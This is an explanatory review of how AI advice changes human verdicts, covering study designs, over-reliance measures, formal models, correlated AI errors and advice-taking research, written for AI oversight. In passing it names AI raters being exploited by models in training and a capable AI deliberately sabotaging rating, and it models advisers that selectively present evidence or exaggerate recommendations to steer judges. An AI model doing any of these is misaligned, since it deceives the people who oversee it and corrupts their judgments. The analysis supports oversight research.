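# What Disagreement Between AI-Assisted and Unaided Human Judgment Tells Overseers

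## The two verdicts and how studies compare them

A person who judges a case with an AI system's help may reach a different conclusion than they would alone. Researchers who study this difference call the person the judge and the source of help the adviser. The adviser supplies a recommendation, evidence or arguments, and the judge makes the decision.

Suppose a company asks a rater to check one factual sentence from a chatbot's answer. The rater searches the web for a few minutes and marks the sentence accurate. The rater then opens an AI fact-checker's analysis, which splits the sentence into separate claims, quotes a web page that contradicts one of them, and labels the sentence inaccurate. The rater switches to "inaccurate". The rater's first verdict is the unaided verdict, the second is the assisted verdict, and a switch like this one is called a changed verdict.

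The switch alone does not show which verdict was right. The fact-checker may have found a page that the rater had missed, or the page may have been out of date and the rater deferred to the fact-checker anyway. The rater may also have been close to undecided and might have marked the sentence differently on another day, even without a fact-checker.

### Why overseers depend on human verdicts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied the task in this example. Paid raters checked sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, some of them with an AI fact-checker of this kind. The study was about supervising AI systems. Developers commonly train a model on human feedback. People rate or compare its outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output they rated highly. If raters regularly mistake fluent falsehoods for facts, training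 rewards the model for producing them. Developers also use human verdicts to evaluate models, and to train and check the AI raters that take over part of the rating.

As AI systems take on harder work, people become less able to check it unaided. Scalable oversight methods use AI help so that people can supervise AI systems on work they could not check well alone. (Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight".) One AI system produces the work, and another, the adviser, helps a human judge assess it. This works best when the adviser's errors are independent, meaning that they do not tend to fall on the same cases as the errors of the judge or of the system under review. If the two models have similar training, they may share a false belief, and the adviser's analysis would then steer the judge away from a correct objection in exactly the cases where the objection mattered.

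Jain and colleagues did not measure how often their fact-checker shared a mistake with Gemini, so the worry that the two share faults is supported here by argument, not data. They give reasons for keeping people involved even where an AI rater is more accurate on average, as theirs was: AI raters may have specific weaknesses that a model in training could learn to exploit, a capable enough AI system might deliberately sabotage the rating, and people remain the authority on what people want.

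### Four outcomes and what a net gain conceals

When researchers have an answer key, a trusted record of the right answers, they can sort each pair of verdicts into four outcomes. The judge may be right both times, go from wrong to right, go from right to wrong, or be wrong both times. If a question has only two possible answers, the verdict changes only when the judge goes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If it has more, as when choosing among several diagnoses, the judge can also switch from one wrong answer to another.

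The change in accuracy equals the number of corrections minus the number of harmful changes, divided by the number of cases. Very different pairs of numbers can produce the same result, as two invented groups show:

| Per 100 cases | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone, right with advice | 68 | 55 |
| Wrong alone, right with advice | 12 | 25 |
| Right alone, wrong with advice | 2 | 15 |
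| Wrong alone, wrong with advice | 18 | 5 |
| Accuracy alone | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy with advice | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy rises by ten points in both groups. But the adviser in group B leads judges to abandon a right answer 15 times in 100, compared with 2 in 100 in group A. A changed verdict is right in 12 of 14 cases in group A and 25 of 40 in group B. An overseer who fears a few catastrophic errors more than many small ones would want to know which adviser was in use, but could not tell from the accuracy figures.

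Accuracy is nonetheless the most common measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people distinguish good AI advice from bad. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions. Eight reported how often people switched after seeing the advice, which does not by itself show whether the switches were improvements.

Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice when it is right. One common explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving enough weight to contrary information. Researchers agree on these broad meanings but count over-reliance differently. An older convention, as Raees and Papangelis describe it, records over-reliance whenever the advice and the final verdict are both wrong, even if the judge had already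 made the same mistake alone. A newer one counts only cases in which the judge's first verdict and the advice disagreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) justifies this restriction on the grounds that nobody can infer reliance from the final verdict when judge and adviser agree from the start.

The same behaviour can produce very different figures depending on the convention a study uses. Suppose judges receive wrong advice in 100 two-answer cases. In 40 they start out wrong and stay wrong. In the other 60 they start out right, but they switch to the wrong answer in 15. The older convention counts all 55 wrong final answers and puts over-reliance at 55%. The measure in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the judge initially disagreed with the advice, which gives 15 out of 60, or 25%. Jain and colleagues compare the error rates of assisted and unassisted raters when the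 adviser is wrong, and their method would show a rise of 15 percentage points.

### Three ways to compare the verdicts

In a before-and-after design, the judge records a verdict, sees the advice immediately afterward, and may then revise the verdict. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 follow similar steps. Of the three designs, only this one lets researchers see an individual judge change a verdict in response to advice. When the verdict is a number, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the judge moves toward the advice as a share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice. A judge who starts at 40, receives advice of 60 and ends at 45 has a weight of advice of 0.25.

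Radiology researchers have long used this design. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US medical regulator for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on scans, says its main advantage is that the two readings are so close together that a reader's own judgment varies little between them. But the second look also gives readers extra time, which may improve their verdicts regardless of the software. And readers who know that help is coming may report too little on the first pass, which makes the software look more helpful than it is. As a remedy, the FDA suggests ending a random share of cases after the unaided reading, and telling readers which ones only after they have committed to their verdicts.

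A separate-groups design gives some judges advice and others none, then compares the two groups. Nobody sees the same case twice, so the assisted verdict can't be affected by memory of an earlier verdict or commitment to it. Jain and colleagues used this design, with ten separate groups of about 72 raters each, so their data contain no instance of a rater changing a verdict, as in the opening example. The design measures a difference in rates, which is enough for an organisation deciding whether a tool raises accuracy on average but provides little information about harmful changes. Groups A and B above would look identical in a separate-groups study. If accuracy is 70% without advice and 80% with it, there could be anywhere from 0 to 20 harmful changes per 100 cases.

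Researchers can try to recover the missing information by making an assumption. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets from eight studies to estimate how often people adopt advice that contradicts their own view. Three of the studies had used separate groups. For these, Berger and colleagues compared the shares of unaided and assisted judges who disagreed with the AI on a case, and counted the proportional drop as the acceptance rate. If 40% disagree without advice and 30% with it, disagreement has fallen by a quarter, so the acceptance rate is 25%. The result is the same whether ten people in a hundred move towards the advice or twenty move towards it and ten move away. Where the assisted group as a whole moved away from the advice, Berger and colleagues set acceptance to zero.

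In a two-session design, each judge sees the same cases with and without advice, with a gap between sessions so that they forget their first answers. It is unclear how long forgetting takes. The FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks. In *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, Nuutinen and Leskelä (2023) found gaps ranging from a few hours to two months. They warned that clinicians may remember difficult cases for a long time, but may also gain experience or change their diagnostic criteria over a long gap. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a review of cancer imaging studies, reports gaps of one week to six months.

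The order of the sessions also matters. In a crossover, half the cases come with advice in the first session and the other half in the second, so that the effects of practice or fatigue cancel out, but not every study does this. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues used, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips without diagnostic advice, then saw the same clips with it at least two weeks later. Any drift in their standards over those weeks would look like an effect of the AI. Berger and colleagues treat such pairs as direct observations of how people respond to advice, but an endoscopist whose first diagnosis differed from the AI's and whose second matched it may simply have seen the clip differently.

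### How often people contradict themselves

People who judge the same case twice sometimes give different answers, even without advice. A rate of changed verdicts means little unless it is compared with this baseline, and none of the common measures in Raees and Papangelis's review accounts for it.

The baseline can be substantial among experts. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists classed tissue samples as positive or negative for a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment, and scored each sample on two different days. Across 4,441 repeated readings, they reversed 4.1% at one cut-off for a positive result and 8.6% at another. Some reversals may reflect learning, because the readings were part of a training course.

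Preferences between chatbot replies, which much AI training relies on, seem less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices between pairs of AI responses after three days. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The remaining 32% may not all be reversals, because people could also rate the two responses about the same. Ten people is also a small sample. Still, the researchers found the slight preferences too inconsistent to use when they tested their models.

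The evidence is broader for moral choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated six of the choices within and across several sessions. On average, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. A rate of changed verdicts compares one answer with another, so these departure rates must be converted before they can be set beside it. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability *d*, independently each time, two of their answers will differ with probability 2*d*(1 − *d*). A departure rate of 6% then implies that about 11% of pairs differ, and a rate of 20% implies 32%. The true figures would be somewhat lower if a few participants account for most of the departures.

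The baseline also depends heavily on the case. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller kidney study, found that people changed their answers 10–18% of the time on contested choices. In its second experiment, the rate was 1% or less on choices where nearly everyone agreed.

Suppose a judge reverses 10% of verdicts on a plain repeat and 12% after seeing AI advice. The advice may have changed more than 2% of verdicts, because it can prevent reversals as well as cause them. If, out of 100 cases, the AI's agreement prevented six reversals and its disagreement caused eight new ones, the total would still be 12, but the advice would have changed 14 verdicts. Berger and colleagues' mathematical model of advice-taking can't represent the prevented reversals, because it assumes that people never change their minds when the AI agrees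 with them.

Inconsistency also distorts the four outcomes, though not the net gain. On two-answer questions, a judge whose accuracy is the same on both occasions must make as many corrections as harmful changes. If that judge reverses ten answers in 100 cases, the results will show five of each, even without an adviser. A study that reports five harmful changes per 100 cases may therefore have measured only the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

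The remedy is a control group that judges the same cases a second time without advice, after the same interval and with the same time to think. Researchers can then compare how often verdicts change in each group and in which direction, since changes caused by the advice should tend to move towards it. The interval has to match because judges are less likely to change a verdict they gave a minute ago than one they gave last month. The control group also needs the same cases because people rarely change their verdicts on easy ones, so a baseline from easy cases would make almost any reaction to advice look large.

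## Formal models of what a changed verdict implies

Overseers often do not know the correct answers in the cases they care about most, so they cannot score each changed verdict as a researcher would. They may still know roughly how accurate the judge and the adviser are on similar cases, and how readily the judge accepts advice. If so, they can use these figures to estimate the chance that a changed verdict is right.

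### The basic formula

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the judge alone is right with probability *h*, the adviser is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. The judge is then wrong and the adviser right in (1 − *h*) × *a* of cases, and the judge is right and the adviser wrong in *h* × (1 − *a*).

The judge accepts only some contrary advice. Let *r* be the chance of adopting it when it is right, and *w* the chance of adopting it when it is wrong. If the judge never changes a verdict that the adviser agrees with, every changed verdict is either a correction or a harmful change. The chance that it is right is the corrections' share of the total:

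P(assisted verdict right, given a change) = (1 − *h*) × *a* × *r* / [(1 − *h*) × *a* × *r* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *w*]

The assisted verdict is the better bet when this comes to more than one half, which happens when

[*a* / (1 − *a*)] × (*r* / *w*) > *h* / (1 − *h*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the judge is right without advice. The left-hand side is the odds that the adviser is right, multiplied by how much more readily the judge accepts right advice than wrong advice. Only the ratio of *r* to *w* matters here. A judge who adopts 60% of contrary advice when it is right and 30% when it is wrong changes verdicts six times as often as one who adopts 10% and 5%, but their changed verdicts are equally likely to be right.

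Berger and colleagues estimated these quantities across their ten datasets, which include skin cancer images, colonoscopy images, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. The AI correctly contradicted the judge in 21% of all cases and wrongly contradicted the judge in 13%. Judges adopted the contrary advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. That works out to about 7.1 corrections and 2.6 harmful changes per 100 cases, so about 73% of changed verdicts were improvements.

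Judges who kept their verdicts against the AI's advice did worse. In every 100 cases, they kept about 10.4 right verdicts and 13.9 wrong ones, so a verdict kept despite disagreement was right only about 43% of the time. In these data, an overseer would have been wrong to treat resistance to the AI as a sign of careful judgment.

An observer could learn fairly little from the judge's reaction. The AI was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements, or 62%. It was right in 73% of those where the judge gave way and 57% of those where the judge held firm. Most of the 73% came from the AI being more accurate than the judges, and only a small part from the judges' ability to recognise good advice.

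The result is different when the judge is more accurate than the adviser. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time alone and the adviser 70%. If the judge favours right advice as strongly as in the pooled data, where 34% divided by 20% gives a ratio of 1.7, then when the verdict changes, the original and assisted verdicts are about equally likely to be right. If the judge cannot tell right advice from wrong, a changed verdict is right only 37% of the time. The table gives the chance that a changed verdict is right for some other combinations.

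| Judge alone | Adviser | *r*/*w* = 1 | *r*/*w* = 1.7 | *r*/*w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 63% | 74% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| 80% | 70% | 37% | 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 70% | 21% | 31% | 44% |

An expert who is right 90% of the time should be wary of changing a verdict because of an adviser that is right 70% of the time, even if the expert is three times as likely to accept good advice as bad.

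### What it costs to check the estimate

An overseer who can obtain answers for some cases can measure the figure directly. Estimating a share of 73% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 76 scored changes. Judges changed fewer than 10% of their verdicts in the pooled data, so finding 76 changes would require roughly 780 cases, each judged both with and without advice. A margin of 5 points would require four times as many cases, about 3,100. These estimates assume that the changes are independent. If a few suggestible judges produce most of them, the audit needs more cases. It must also be repeated when the developer replaces the adviser with a new model.

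The pooled rates warrant some caution. They imply that advice raised accuracy by 4.5 points, but when Berger and colleagues modelled accuracy directly, their results implied a net gain of only about 3 points. In that model, advice raised accuracy by 5.5 points when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, and lowered it by 5.3 points when the AI was wrong. Some judges may have started in agreement with the AI and moved away from it, which the formula rules out. Counting movement away from the advice as zero may also have inflated the adoption rates.

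### Telling good advice from bad, and willingness to take it

Two different judges can have the same ratio of *r* to *w*. One may be fairly good at recognizing good advice and accept a lot of it, while the other is worse at recognizing it but accepts only the most convincing cases. Berger and colleagues separate the ability to recognize good advice from the willingness to accept advice using signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for studying how people distinguish signal from noise.

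Imagine that each piece of contrary advice strikes the judge as more or less convincing. Right advice is more convincing on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the judge accepts whatever passes a certain threshold. Discrimination, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written *c*, is how far the threshold sits above the midpoint between them. A positive *c* means that the judge tends to reject advice, and a negative *c* means that the judge tends to accept it. Researchers calculate both from the adoption rates:

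*d*′ = z(*r*) − z(*w*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*r*) + z(*w*)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(20%) is about −0.84. The pooled rates give a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. A judge with that *d*′, shown one right and one wrong piece of advice side by side, would find the right one more convincing about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges were therefore poor at recognising good advice, and the positive *c* means they were also reluctant to take advice, whether right or wrong.

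The next table keeps the disagreements from the pooled data and varies the judge. All figures are per 100 cases.

| Judge | Corrections | Harmful changes | Changed verdicts that are right | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the pooled data | 7.1 | 2.6 | 73% | 4.5 |
| Same discrimination, far more reluctant (*c* = 1.5) | 2.1 | 0.6 | 79% | 1.5 |
| Same discrimination, neutral (*c* = 0) | 12.3 | 5.4 | 69% | 6.9 |
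| Accepts all contrary advice | 21.0 | 13.0 | 62% | 8.0 |
| Double the discrimination, same reluctance | 8.9 | 1.9 | 82% | 7.0 |

A high share of correct changes is weak evidence of good judgment on its own, because a judge can achieve it by rarely changing a verdict. The judge who accepts every AI verdict gains the most accuracy, since this AI is better than the judges on average, but also adopts all 13 of the AI errors that a person had caught. Doubling the judge's discrimination produces about the same net gain as using a neutral threshold, but causes only roughly a third as many harmful changes.

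Whether to work on people's discrimination or their willingness to accept advice depends on the task. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they could have gained a great deal by accepting more advice. In another, people judging whether book reviews were positive were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their threshold for accepting advice was already close to neutral, and only much better discrimination would have helped. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall improvement in discrimination when the AI explained its answers. They also did not find that weaker judges were systematically more willing to take advice than stronger ones, although weaker judges have more to gain from it.

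### Where the inputs go wrong

The formula combines the two accuracy figures as if the judge's and adviser's errors were independent, but both tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. In the earlier example, the judge is right 80% of the time and the adviser 70%. If their errors are independent, then in 100 cases the adviser is right in 14 disagreements, the judge is right in 24, and both are wrong in 6 cases. If they share four more mistakes at the same accuracy, each one removes one disagreement of each kind, which leaves 10 and 20. The adviser's share of correct verdicts in disagreements falls from 37% to 33%. Extra shared mistakes would raise that share if the adviser were the more accurate of the two.

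Shared mistakes do more harm when judge and adviser agree. If their errors are independent, an agreed verdict is wrong in 6 of 62 cases, or about 10%. With the shared mistakes, it is wrong in 10 of 70, or about 14%. The verdict doesn't change in any of those ten cases, so an overseer who inspects only changed verdicts will miss them all. The pooled data suggest that judges and the AI do share some mistakes. The AI was right 77% of the time, and the disagreement figures imply that judges alone were right about 69% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7% of cases, but the data imply about 10%. Averaging ten unlike tasks may explain part of that difference.

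The accuracy figures also have to come from cases like the one in dispute. In one of the ten datasets, ChatGPT 3.5 checked 40 political headlines, half of them true. It identified 90% of the false headlines, but it wrongly labelled 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65%. Its overall accuracy was 52%, but when it labelled a headline false, it was right about 82% of the time. If a judge thought a headline was true and the AI called it false, putting 52% into the formula would greatly understate the AI's reliability.

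In oversight, by contrast, an adviser's overall accuracy can easily overstate its reliability in the cases that matter. If the system under review is right 90% of the time, an adviser that approves everything is 90% accurate, but it is wrong whenever the system is wrong, which is when the judge's objection matters. The overseer needs to know how accurate the adviser is on the system's mistakes, which are usually rare and, where people struggle to check the work, hard to collect.

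A third problem is that the judge may reverse some verdicts even without advice. If such reversals account for two of the 7.1 corrections and two of the 2.6 harmful changes, then about 90% of the changes the advice caused were improvements, and 73% understates the advice's value. The formula also needs extra terms for questions with more than two possible answers.

### Why free information can still hurt a judge

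Advice can make a judge less accurate, even though the judge is free to ignore it, but it can't do this to an ideal reasoner on average. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who reasons perfectly about probabilities never lowers their expected result by looking at free information before they choose. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found an earlier version of this idea in unpublished notes that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces another to a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

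Neth gives an example in *Rational Aversion to Information*. Two horses are equally likely to win a race. A bet on either one wins $1 or loses $2, so the best choice is not to bet, which gains nothing. The bettor can get an accurate weather forecast for free. One horse has a three-in-four chance of winning in rain, and the other has the same chance in sunshine. After hearing the forecast, the bettor can back the favoured horse and expect to gain 25 cents.

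In general, the theorem compares two quantities:

Σ P(*e*) × max EU(act, given *e*) ≥ max EU(act)

EU stands for expected utility, the average value of an act weighted by the chances of its outcomes, and *e* runs over everything the reasoner might learn. On the left, the reasoner picks the best act for each possible piece of evidence, while on the right, the reasoner picks one act for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because the reasoner could still choose the same act for every piece of evidence. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that sets the best tax scheme for each state separately, which must raise the total at least as much as the best single scheme for the whole country. The information is worth something whenever a possible result would change the choice.

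The theorem is about what a reasoner can expect before seeing the evidence, so true information will sometimes mislead even an ideal reasoner. Still, an ideal reasoner's assisted verdict would always deserve priority over the unaided one. Real judges violate the theorem's premises in several ways.

Judges who consult an AI may misjudge the weight of what they read. Neth shows that a reasoner who suspects this about themselves can have good reason to refuse free information. Suppose Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and can watch the first toss beforehand. If the first toss lands heads, Ann should think heads two-thirds likely on the second, which makes a $1 bet at even odds worth 33 cents. But Ann might overreact, become 90% confident and instead take a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which at the true odds loses $2 on average. (At exactly 90% the two bets look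 equally good, so the example needs slightly more confidence.) If Ann thinks the chance of overreacting is above one in seven, it is better not to watch. Judges face the same trade-off when an AI's advice usually helps a little but occasionally makes them far too confident in a serious mistake.

Raters may also be unable to tell exactly what they have learned. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. An observer who glances at it can only narrow the position down to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the observer wrongly concludes that the position is probably even. If the hand is at an even position, the observer makes the opposite mistake, so the glance is always misleading about whether the position is odd or even. The example works only if the observer cannot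 tell which position is in the middle of the range, and some philosophers deny that anyone could be in that situation. This problem is probably a smaller danger for raters than misjudged weight, though a judge who skims a long AI analysis may likewise keep an impression without knowing which facts produced it.

The most important premise here is that people are choosing for themselves. As Neth notes, Good pointed out in 1974 that the argument fails for someone deciding whether another person should learn more, which is the position overseers are in. Suppose a judge who is right 80% of the time believes that an adviser is right 90% of the time. The judge will sensibly follow the adviser whenever they disagree and expect to improve. If the overseer knows that the adviser is right only 60% of the time, the overseer should expect the judge's accuracy to fall to 60%. The theorem gives the overseer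 no assurance, even though the judge has reasoned correctly from a mistaken belief.

The theorem holds even if the reasoner can't list in advance what they might learn, provided that they meet Skyrms's condition of trusting the coming change of mind. They trust it if, on the supposition that they will end up 80% confident of something, they are already 80% confident of it now. An overseer can apply an equivalent test to assisted judges by checking whether those who report 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. If they are right only 60% of the time, the advice is making them more confident than their accuracy justifies.

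### Advisers who choose what to show

Good's theorem implies that an ideal judge ends up no worse off with evidence than without it, but not that the judge gains anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models an adviser who designs the evidence to get a particular verdict. In its example, the adviser is a prosecutor who wants convictions. Thirty of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge acquits everyone if there is no evidence, and convicts the 30 guilty defendants if an investigation always reveals the truth.

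The prosecutor can do better by choosing which tests to run. The prosecutor's best design incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with an incriminating result is then 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts all 60. The judge reasons perfectly and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, yet convicts twice as many people as are guilty. The prosecutor's only constraint is that the judge's belief in guilt, averaged over all possible results, must stay at 30%.

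The judge is right in 70 cases out of 100, with or without the prosecutor's evidence. The evidence changes 60 verdicts, 30 from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong, so accuracy doesn't fall, as Good's theorem requires, but it doesn't rise either. The adviser, here the prosecutor, gets the entire benefit of the information without lying. A fully revealing investigation would have made all 100 verdicts right.

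Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor must report the full result honestly. Suppose the prosecutor secretly runs the test twice on each defendant, with independent results, and reports only an incriminating result if either test gives one. At least one test now incriminates about 47 of the 70 innocent defendants. A judge who believes there was only one test convicts 77 people and gets 53 of 100 verdicts right, fewer than the 70 possible with no evidence. A judge who knew about the second test would see that guilt was only 39% likely after an incriminating report, and would acquit. An AI adviser that searches dozens of web pages and quotes two of them can select evidence in the same way. A judge who checks that both quotations are genuine would still need to know how the adviser chose them.

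Discounting advice may not protect a judge from an adviser who knows the discount, because the adviser can allow for it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a judge who treats a recommendation as an honest but imprecise estimate and moves part of the way towards it. The adviser picks the recommendation that will bring the judge to a chosen target. If the judge starts at 40 and has a weight of advice of 0.25, an adviser who wants a final answer of 45 recommends 60, and one who wants 60 recommends 120. An overseer who sees the judge move from 40 to 45 after advice of 60 can't tell whether the adviser believed the answer was 60 or 45. The exaggeration helps the judge if the target is the true answer, but the recommendation is still not a report of what the adviser believes.

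In this model, a second AI doesn't protect the judge from steering if the adviser can predict its answer and knows that the judge will always consult it, because the adviser can then offset it completely. Steering becomes imperfect only if the adviser is unsure whether the judge will consult the second AI or can't fully predict its answer. Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment with 69 people. When two AI sources were available, participants used both but kept about a third of the weight on their own first estimate, which is broadly how the model's judge behaves. A crude attempt to offset one AI's error with the other's advice reduced the participants' final error but did not remove it.

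### Why several advisers may count as little more than one

A judge who doubts one AI may ask several, and find it hard to hold out when they all disagree with the judge. The classic reason to trust such a panel is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each member is right more often than not and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out what a judge should conclude from different votes. If *K* independent advisers each have accuracy *p* and all agree, they are right with probability

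1 / (1 + [(1 − *p*) / *p*]^*K*)

If each adviser is right 70% of the time, three who agree are right 93% of the time, and nine who agree are right more than 99.9% of the time. When advisers split, the chance that the majority is right depends only on its margin, so an 8–6 majority is right 84.5% of the time, the same as two advisers who agree.

Shared errors undermine all these figures. Unanimity looks the same to the judge whether every adviser is right or every adviser has made the same mistake. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. A common formula estimates that number. If *k* advisers' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together, then

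effective number = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*]

However many advisers the judge adds, this number can't pass 1/*φ*.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the main set of 1,000 items, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent advisers. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. All nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and a third of the items came from those that divided the annotators most. Some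 of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose.

Models' errors look even more alike in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions about future events and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.1 to 1.2 independent advisers.

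The correlation between models' errors reported in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) partly reflects the events being forecast. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so a high correlation doesn't prove that the models share a flaw. But when the correlation is that high, asking a third model removes very little of the error.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. On one benchmark, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

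Suppose nine advisers unanimously contradict a judge who is right 80% of the time alone, and the judge's errors are independent of theirs. If a unanimous panel were right 99.99% of the time, as Kohli calculates for independent voters, the judge would almost certainly be wrong. At the panel's measured accuracy of 90.9%, the judge is right in about 29% of such disagreements. Adding a tenth model of the same kind would raise the effective number of advisers only from 2.18 to 2.21. Adding a person whose errors fall on different cases could raise it by up to one, but only if that person reaches a verdict before seeing the models' answers. Berger and colleagues tested an alternative to AI advice based on this principle.

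## Psychology experiments on taking advice

The formulas above take the judge's willingness to accept advice as given. Psychologists have spent three decades measuring it, mostly by asking people to estimate quantities such as distances, prices or calories. Their standard procedure, the judge–advisor system, goes back to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). The judge makes an estimate, sees the advice, and then makes a final estimate. Researchers usually report the weight of advice, which is the judge's movement toward the advice as a share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice. It is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it fully.

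### What a low weight costs

Suppose that judge and adviser are equally accurate, that their errors are independent, and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. Call the error variance of each estimate (its average squared error) 1. If the judge gives the advice a weight of *w*, the error variance of the final estimate is

(1 − *w*)² + *w*²

At a weight of 0.5 this comes to 0.5, so moving halfway to the adviser's estimate removes half the error variance. At 0.3 it comes to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so 42% is removed. A judge who always moves 30% of the way therefore still gets most of the benefit of the advice.

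The loss is much greater if 0.3 is an average of very different responses. A judge who moves halfway toward the advice in 60% of cases and ignores it in the rest also averages 0.3, but 70% of the error variance remains. A judge who adopts the advice outright in 30% of cases and ignores it in the rest gains nothing unless they can tell which estimate is better, because each final estimate is still one person's guess.

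People often respond in this uneven way. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people tend either to choose one of the two estimates or to average them, and that averaging was more effective. Their model compares the strategies by the judge's chance of picking the better estimate, the difference in accuracy between the two sources, and how much their errors overlap. The formula above shows that, when the errors are independent, the average is better than the judge's own estimate unless the adviser's error variance is more than three times the judge's.

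By the same calculation, adopting the advice outright beats averaging only if the adviser's error variance is less than a third of the judge's. An AI adviser may be that much better on some tasks. The best weight on its advice is then at least 0.75, so a judge who moves only halfway toward it gives it too little weight.

### How much weight people give

In *Taking advice*, one of the founding studies, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave people low, medium or high levels of training on a judgment task, then tested them with advice but without feedback. Everyone took more advice from advisers with more experience than themselves, and the amount depended on the size of the difference. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because people are reluctant to reject help completely.

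Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as a way of sharing responsibility when a mistake would be costly. If that is right, an overseer who sees more changed verdicts in high-stakes cases can't assume that the adviser was more helpful there, because some judges may have changed their verdicts to share responsibility.

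*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) is the largest summary of this research, combining 346 results from 129 datasets and 17,296 participants. On average, judges moved 39% of the way from their own estimate toward the advice (a weight of 0.39). How far they moved depended mainly on what they had heard about the adviser. They moved 48% of the way when the description suggested good advice, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it suggested poor advice.

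The difference between neutral and poor advisers is small, and Bailey and colleagues treat the two as equivalent in their discussion, although one of their statistical models shows a difference. They connect the finding to Yaniv and Kleinberger's argument in 2000 that judges weigh the risk of bad advice from an average adviser more heavily than the chance of good advice, and so treat average advisers much like bad ones.

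The true weights may be somewhat lower, because Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the literature. A standard correction for this reduces the figure for well-regarded advisers from 48% to 41%. They also conclude that the perceived quality of advice affects how much weight people give it, but its actual accuracy does not. The evidence that accuracy has no effect is thin, because they could code accuracy for only 35% of the results and left it out of their combined model.

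The kind of question mattered too. With neutral advisers, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain questions, such as stock forecasts or ratings of a service. People therefore relied more on advice when its quality was harder for anyone to check.

### Why people discount advice

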